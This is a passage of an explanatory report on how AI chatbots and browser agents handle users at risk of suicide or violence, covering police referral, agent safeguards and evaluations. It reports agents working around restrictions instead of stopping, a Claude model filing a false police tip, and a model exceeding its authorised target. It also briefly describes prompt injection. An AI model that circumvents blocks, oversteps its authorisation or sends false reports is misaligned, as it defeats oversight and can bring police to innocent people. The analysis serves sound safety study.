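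Fear of being reported could also stop people from confiding in a chatbot. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports that users reacted angrily in August 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might pass conversations to the police. Cheon and colleagues cite Tucker's study of searches after the 2013 surveillance revelations and another study that found a fall in visits to some Wikipedia articles. That evidence is indirect, and nobody has yet measured whether referral policies change what people tell chatbots. If they do, companies would detect fewer dangerous users, because some of those users would stop confiding too.

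Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims consider silence from OpenAI the greater danger. They began suing the company in April 2026, arguing that it could have prevented the shooting. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

The police have said less in public about where the threshold should be. After the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them and that investigators were reviewing the attacker's online activity, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Experience with child sexual abuse material suggests that the volume of reports could become a problem. American platforms must report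 such material to a national clearinghouse, and a 2024 study cited by Cheon and colleagues found that low-quality reports and high volume had overloaded the police.

Cheon and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company would normally report only an imminent threat to an identifiable target, after a person had reviewed the case. It could make an exception for someone who had made concrete preparations but had not named a target or date, if the reviewer found a real intention and ability to attack. In less serious cases, it would warn the user, restrict the account or suggest counselling. OpenAI has not published the June 2025 chats, so it is unclear whether they would have qualified for the exception.

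Specialists in threat assessment work on cases where there is concern about someone but no sign of an imminent threat. They judge from the person's behaviour whether they are moving towards violence, and try to intervene early. Ingram argues in *The Handler Was the App* that the United States is cutting support for this local work just as it matters most. Without these specialists, a company worried about such a user has few options other than the police.

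## AI agents that can act on a harmful request

When a chatbot answers a dangerous question, the user still has to act on the information. An AI agent can act for the user by searching, comparing sellers, placing an order, booking a room and writing to people, often while the user is doing something else. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, most tasks take 5 to 30 minutes, and users can schedule a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly.

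This removes some of the effort that makes restrictions on suicide methods work. The user types one sentence and the software does the looking.

An agent also divides a task into steps that can each look harmless. Finding out where someone works, checking when the building opens and booking a morning ride there could be preparation for an attack or for a surprise visit to a friend. A filter that checks one step at a time would approve all three. The danger can be seen only in the task as a whole, or in something the user said earlier.

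An agent may not know what the user said in earlier chats. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it turned off ChatGPT's memory to keep malicious web pages from tricking the agent into leaking personal information, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). As a result, the agent could not use memory to find out whether a user asking it to buy something had recently talked about suicide in another chat.

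OpenAI has since built a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with and without it, using conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message usually reveals the danger. Astra, released in September 2026, did significantly better than earlier models. A purchase is harder to judge than a conversation because the order may contain no sign of distress.

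### Helpline notices that only software sees

When an agent searches for a user, the search engine shows its helpline notice to the agent. The user sees what the agent reports back, which may be a list of products or a short summary, and may never see the notice unless the agent passes it on. This is an inference from how agents work, not a test result.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists occasions when Google's browser agent asks for approval or returns control to the user, but encountering a helpline notice is not among them. The agent might still mention the notice, and a user watching the browser tab could see it. Researchers could test whether the helpline number reaches the user by adapting the audits of Google's notices described earlier, giving agents the same kinds of search.

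Agents could also distort the measures that researchers rely on. Suppose 4% of people click on a notice. If agents came to make half of the searches and never clicked, the click-through rate would fall to 2% even though people responded as before. The reissue rate would probably rise, because an agent may run several searches for one request. If an agent clicked on a charity's advertisement, the charity could pay for a visit that no person made.

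### The companies' published rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for what their agents may do in a browser. The table combines the OpenAI and Google documents with Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*.

| Rule | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | Auto browse (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred sites | Certain sites associated with harmful or illicit activities | High-risk sites, such as adult sites and known sources of pirated content | Sites not relevant to the task |
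| Needs the user's approval | Purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations | Starting a task, sending messages, submitting forms, opening sites with highly sensitive health or financial data |
| May hand to the user | Logging in | None listed | Final payment, accepting terms, creating an account |
| Refuses | Regulated goods, gambling, account transfers | All purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions | Tasks that may break Google's policy on prohibited uses |
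| Pausing or stopping | Pauses on sensitive sites if the user leaves or becomes inactive | In automatic mode, asks before each step after repeated blocks | User can press "Stop" or take over |

Most of these rules guard against mistakes by the agent and against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack the agent. Asking the user to confirm an order can catch both, because the user will notice that the agent is about to buy the wrong thing. It helps much less when the user intends harm. Someone who wants to harm themselves can confirm the order, and the extra step only slows them down.

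Agents may not always need the user's approval to act. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that ChatGPT agent can ask for feedback and, in some cases, go ahead if the user doesn't reply. This is convenient for booking a restaurant, but silence is a poor basis for continuing when the user may be in danger. Anthropic also offers a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which nothing automatically checks what Claude does.

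The rules on purchases would lead to three different outcomes for the same order. Claude in Chrome would refuse to buy anything for anyone, including a person at risk. Google's agent could fill the basket and ask the user to pay. ChatGPT agent could complete the order after a confirmation if the goods were unregulated and it did not detect a risk of self-harm. In the first two cases, the user could still finish the purchase by hand within minutes.

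None of the published examples of barred sites are about suicide or extremism, although OpenAI's category is broad enough to include such sites. Anthropic also warns that it has probably missed some sites even in the categories it names.

### Tests of agents on harmful tasks

OpenAI's 2025 tests covered ChatGPT agent's replies in conversation and its refusal of harmful tasks. The conversations were modelled on real use but chosen to be difficult, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. The earlier model is o3 in the chat tests and, in the test of high-stakes financial tasks, an o3-based version of Operator, OpenAI's previous browser agent.

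| Test | ChatGPT agent | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: safe replies about suicidal or self-harm intent | 90.8% | 86.6% |
| Chat: safe replies to requests for self-harm instructions | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Chat: safe replies about extremism | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Chat: safe replies about violent wrongdoing | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| Acting: refused tasks that invade privacy | 98.5% | – |
| Acting: refused gambling and similar tasks | 97.0% | – |
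| Acting: refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89.0% | 98% |

The new agent did better than o3 in every category of the difficult chat test but worse than the o3 version of Operator on high-stakes financial tasks, failing 11% of the time compared with Operator's 2%. A model can therefore become safer in conversation without becoming safer in everything it does. The two sets of tests used different requests, so the results can't show whether the agent was more or less likely to act on a harmful request than to answer one.

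OpenAI also measured how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should. The agent asked in 91.0% of relevant cases, which the company considers an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These are good results for a safeguard against mistakes, but they do not show whether the agent would recognise that a user was in danger.

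The 2026 tests are more relevant to agents because evaluators score the actions a model takes as well as its final message, in what OpenAI calls agentic safe completions. An agent could send a sympathetic reply with a helpline number after it has already placed the order. OpenAI found that Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at recognising harm in such requests and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI's examples include requests for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud.

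OpenAI ran these tests itself, on difficult cases and without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. The results are evidence of improvement over the earlier model, but they don't measure how often agents cause harm or show whether Astra refuses the same requests in both settings.

To find out, researchers would have to give a model each request twice, once as a question and once as a task. Suppose it refused 95 of 100 harmful requests in chat and 85 when it could act. It would then have accepted as tasks between 10 and 15 of the requests it refused in chat. Publishing the results for each pair of requests would give the exact number, which cannot be worked out from the two averages alone.

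A test would also have to record the step at which the agent stopped. A chatbot can refuse before it has done anything, but an agent may not recognise the danger until the eighth of ten steps. By then it may have gathered the information or filled a shopping basket, so even if it refuses, the user may have little left to do.

### Displacement inside the agent

In October 2026 Anthropic described several kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models during tests and internal use. Most were forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. The cases, some of which involved US government websites, had "minimal real-world impact", according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company is changing its training to make such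 behaviour less likely.

An agent that works around a block tries another site or wording on the person's behalf, so displacement no longer depends on whether the person keeps trying. The person may not know that a block occurred, because the agent reports only the result. A block that would have made them stop and think then has no effect on them.

Agents can also try more alternatives than most people would. Suppose filters stop 90% of the routes to some harmful material, and each route works or fails independently of the others. A person who tries only two routes has a 19% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In the formula for harm averted, the agent raises s, the share of blocked activity that moves elsewhere, even though the user is no more determined.

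Anthropic's examples are not evidence that agents behave this way with requests about suicide or violence. A model that works around an obstacle in an ordinary task might stop if it recognised that the task was dangerous. But it might miss the danger, especially if the block was the only sign of it.

Training can probably reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This doesn't prove that Astra never would. If OpenAI had run 100 trials, a model that fails 3% of the time would still have had about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

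Some agents are designed so that a task can continue after one action is blocked or stopped. In Claude's automatic mode, a safety check can block an action, and Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. When ChatGPT agent reaches a barred site, the task does not proceed "for that source", which leaves other sources available. If a user stops Google's Gemini Spark from browsing, it may continue with a remote browser or another tool, or it may abandon the task. The user has to give a separate command to cancel the whole task.

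These designs make sense when the user's goal is harmless but the agent's first way of reaching it is unsafe. If a download looks infected, the user will want the agent to find a clean copy. But when a suicidal person asks for something they could use to harm themselves, the goal itself is harmful, and switching to another seller doesn't make the request any safer. An agent therefore needs the reason for a block, because a bare error message makes a block on a harmful goal look like a broken link.

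### Reports that nobody asked for

An agent with a browser or an email account could also contact the police, a relative or a helpline on its own initiative, but its report could be wrong. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder although it had none, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

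Claude's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it was not trying to protect anyone. The case therefore provides little evidence about how often an agent would report a user it was worried about, but it does show that an agent can submit a false statement to a police system through an ordinary public form.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly 12 weeks later. The spam filter prevented any harm from this false tip, but such a filter might also discard a true tip sent by software.

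A false report about a user would be serious because it could bring police to the person's door. An agent can mistake a novel, a joke or a quotation for a real plan, and thousands of copies of the same agent could make the same mistake. An agent that files its own report also bypasses the staff who review a company's referrals to police.

Secret reports would also conflict with some published rules. Google's agent is supposed to ask for approval before it sends a message or submits a form, and OpenAI trains its agent to ask for confirmation before sending an email. If agents made an exception for reports about the user, people could no longer rely on being asked first. The agent can avoid the conflict by offering to help the user write to someone they trust.

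### How many warnings would be wrong

The case for any of these responses depends on how often the agent is right about the user. In a hypothetical example, an agent has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are at risk of suicide. Its detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
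| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector is right about 99% of users overall, but for each person it correctly flags as at risk, it wrongly flags about 11 others. Responding to a flag is therefore worthwhile only if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than about 11 times the average harm to someone who isn't.

An unnecessary offer of help might take up ten seconds of a user's time. With eleven wrong flags for each correct one, that adds up to less than two minutes per person correctly flagged, so the offer has to do very little good to be worthwhile. A wrong block might take up half an hour because the user has to do the task by hand, which adds up to about five and a half hours per person correctly flagged. That lost time is easily justified if the block prevents an injury, but not if the person at risk completes the purchase another way. A wrong block also does much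 more harm when the task is urgent, such as ordering a prescription or booking a journey to hospital.

Besides losing time, some people would find an offer of help intrusive, and others would feel accused when an agent refused an innocent order.

Agents work in steps, which makes false positives more common. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a harmless task of ten steps has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. If each of the 99,900 users not at risk ran one such task, about 9,550 of them would be flagged. Even if the detector caught all 100 people at risk, only about one in 97 flagged users would be at risk. Real errors tend to repeat for the same user, so fewer users would be flagged in practice, but checking every step separately is still a poor way to find people at risk.

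A second check can identify which flagged users may need more than an offer of help. Suppose that a closer look at the whole conversation keeps 80% of the correctly flagged users and 5% of the wrongly flagged ones. That leaves 72 people at risk and about 50 others, so roughly six in ten of the remaining flags are correct. But the two checks together have missed 28 of the original 100 people at risk. A company could offer help to all 1,089 users flagged by the first check and reserve blocks for the smaller group, so that someone missed by the second check would still see a helpline number.

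### Two requests

The choice depends on the evidence about the user. For example, a user who has told the agent about suicidal thoughts might ask it to buy an item that has ordinary uses but could also be used for self-harm. Another user who asks for a collection of an extremist group's material may be a researcher.

| Response | The purchase | The extremist material |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Buys the item | Downloads and sorts everything it can find |
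| Block | Declines the order | Declines the task |
| Friction | Delays the order | Asks what the material is for |
| Redirection | Asks about the suicidal thoughts and offers a helpline | Suggests published research or an archive that checks its users |
| Partial compliance | Buys the rest of the shopping list and says what it left out | Describes the group's history and claims, leaves out operational instructions and says so |
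| Escalation | Alerts a contact the user has chosen | Sends the case to the company's reviewers |

In the first case, the agent has good reason to decline the order. The warning comes from the user's own words, so the probability of danger is much higher than one in 12. If half of the people in this position were at risk, half of the blocks would be correct. A harmless user would lose little by waiting for one item.

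Declining is not enough, because the user can order the item without the agent. The agent could explain that it is worried about the purchase because of what the user said earlier, ask whether they are safe now and offer to contact a helpline or a friend with them. If the danger seemed immediate, it would put emergency help first. Pretending the item was out of stock would be a mistake, since the user might try another shop and would have less reason to trust the agent if they found out.

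A confirmation button would do little here, and handing control back to the user at the payment page could be worse, because the item would already be in the basket, one click from purchase. An agent that recognises the danger late should remove the item before it returns control. It should also treat a request for the same item from another seller as the same request.

Delaying a purchase could help if the crisis is brief, but an order that goes through automatically the next day could arrive while the person is still in danger. It would be safer for the agent to ask again before it buys anything. A user may also have scheduled an order before they became suicidal, and the agent would miss this if it checked only when the order was scheduled.

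The restriction should also expire, so that an agent doesn't still refuse to buy ordinary household goods for someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts a year ago. The companies' published rules for browser agents don't include a time limit, and choosing one is as much a clinical question as a technical one.

The request for extremist material is much weaker evidence of danger, since only the subject is suspicious. Students, journalists, content moderators and relatives of recruits could all make it. If 10 out of 1,000 people who asked wanted to help the group, a block would turn away 99 people with legitimate reasons for each supporter it stopped. The supporters might also be the most willing to look for the material elsewhere.

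Full compliance also carries a risk, because an agent can turn scattered pages into an organised, translated library that would be more useful to a recruiter than any single search result. Partial compliance avoids much of this risk. The agent could gather academic studies, court records and news reports, and describe the group's own publications without copying their instructions for violence. It should also say what it left out and which sites it could not open.

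Asking about the user's purpose would help the agent choose suitable sources, but the agent cannot verify the answer, and a supporter can claim to be a student. A university could give better evidence by managing its own researchers' accounts. An archive that checks its users can better judge who should get full copies of the material than an agent that has only a one-sentence explanation.

The general limits on browser agents make it less likely that an agent will put a curious student in direct contact with recruiters. Collecting material from a closed group might require creating an account or messaging a member. Claude in Chrome cannot create accounts. Google's agent may hand account creation to the user, and it is meant to ask before sending a message.

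This evidence would not justify reporting the user to the police, because an interest in a group is not a plan to attack anyone. That could change if the user also asked for a particular person's address or movements. The agent would then have to judge the requests together, since neither a reading list nor an address reveals much alone.
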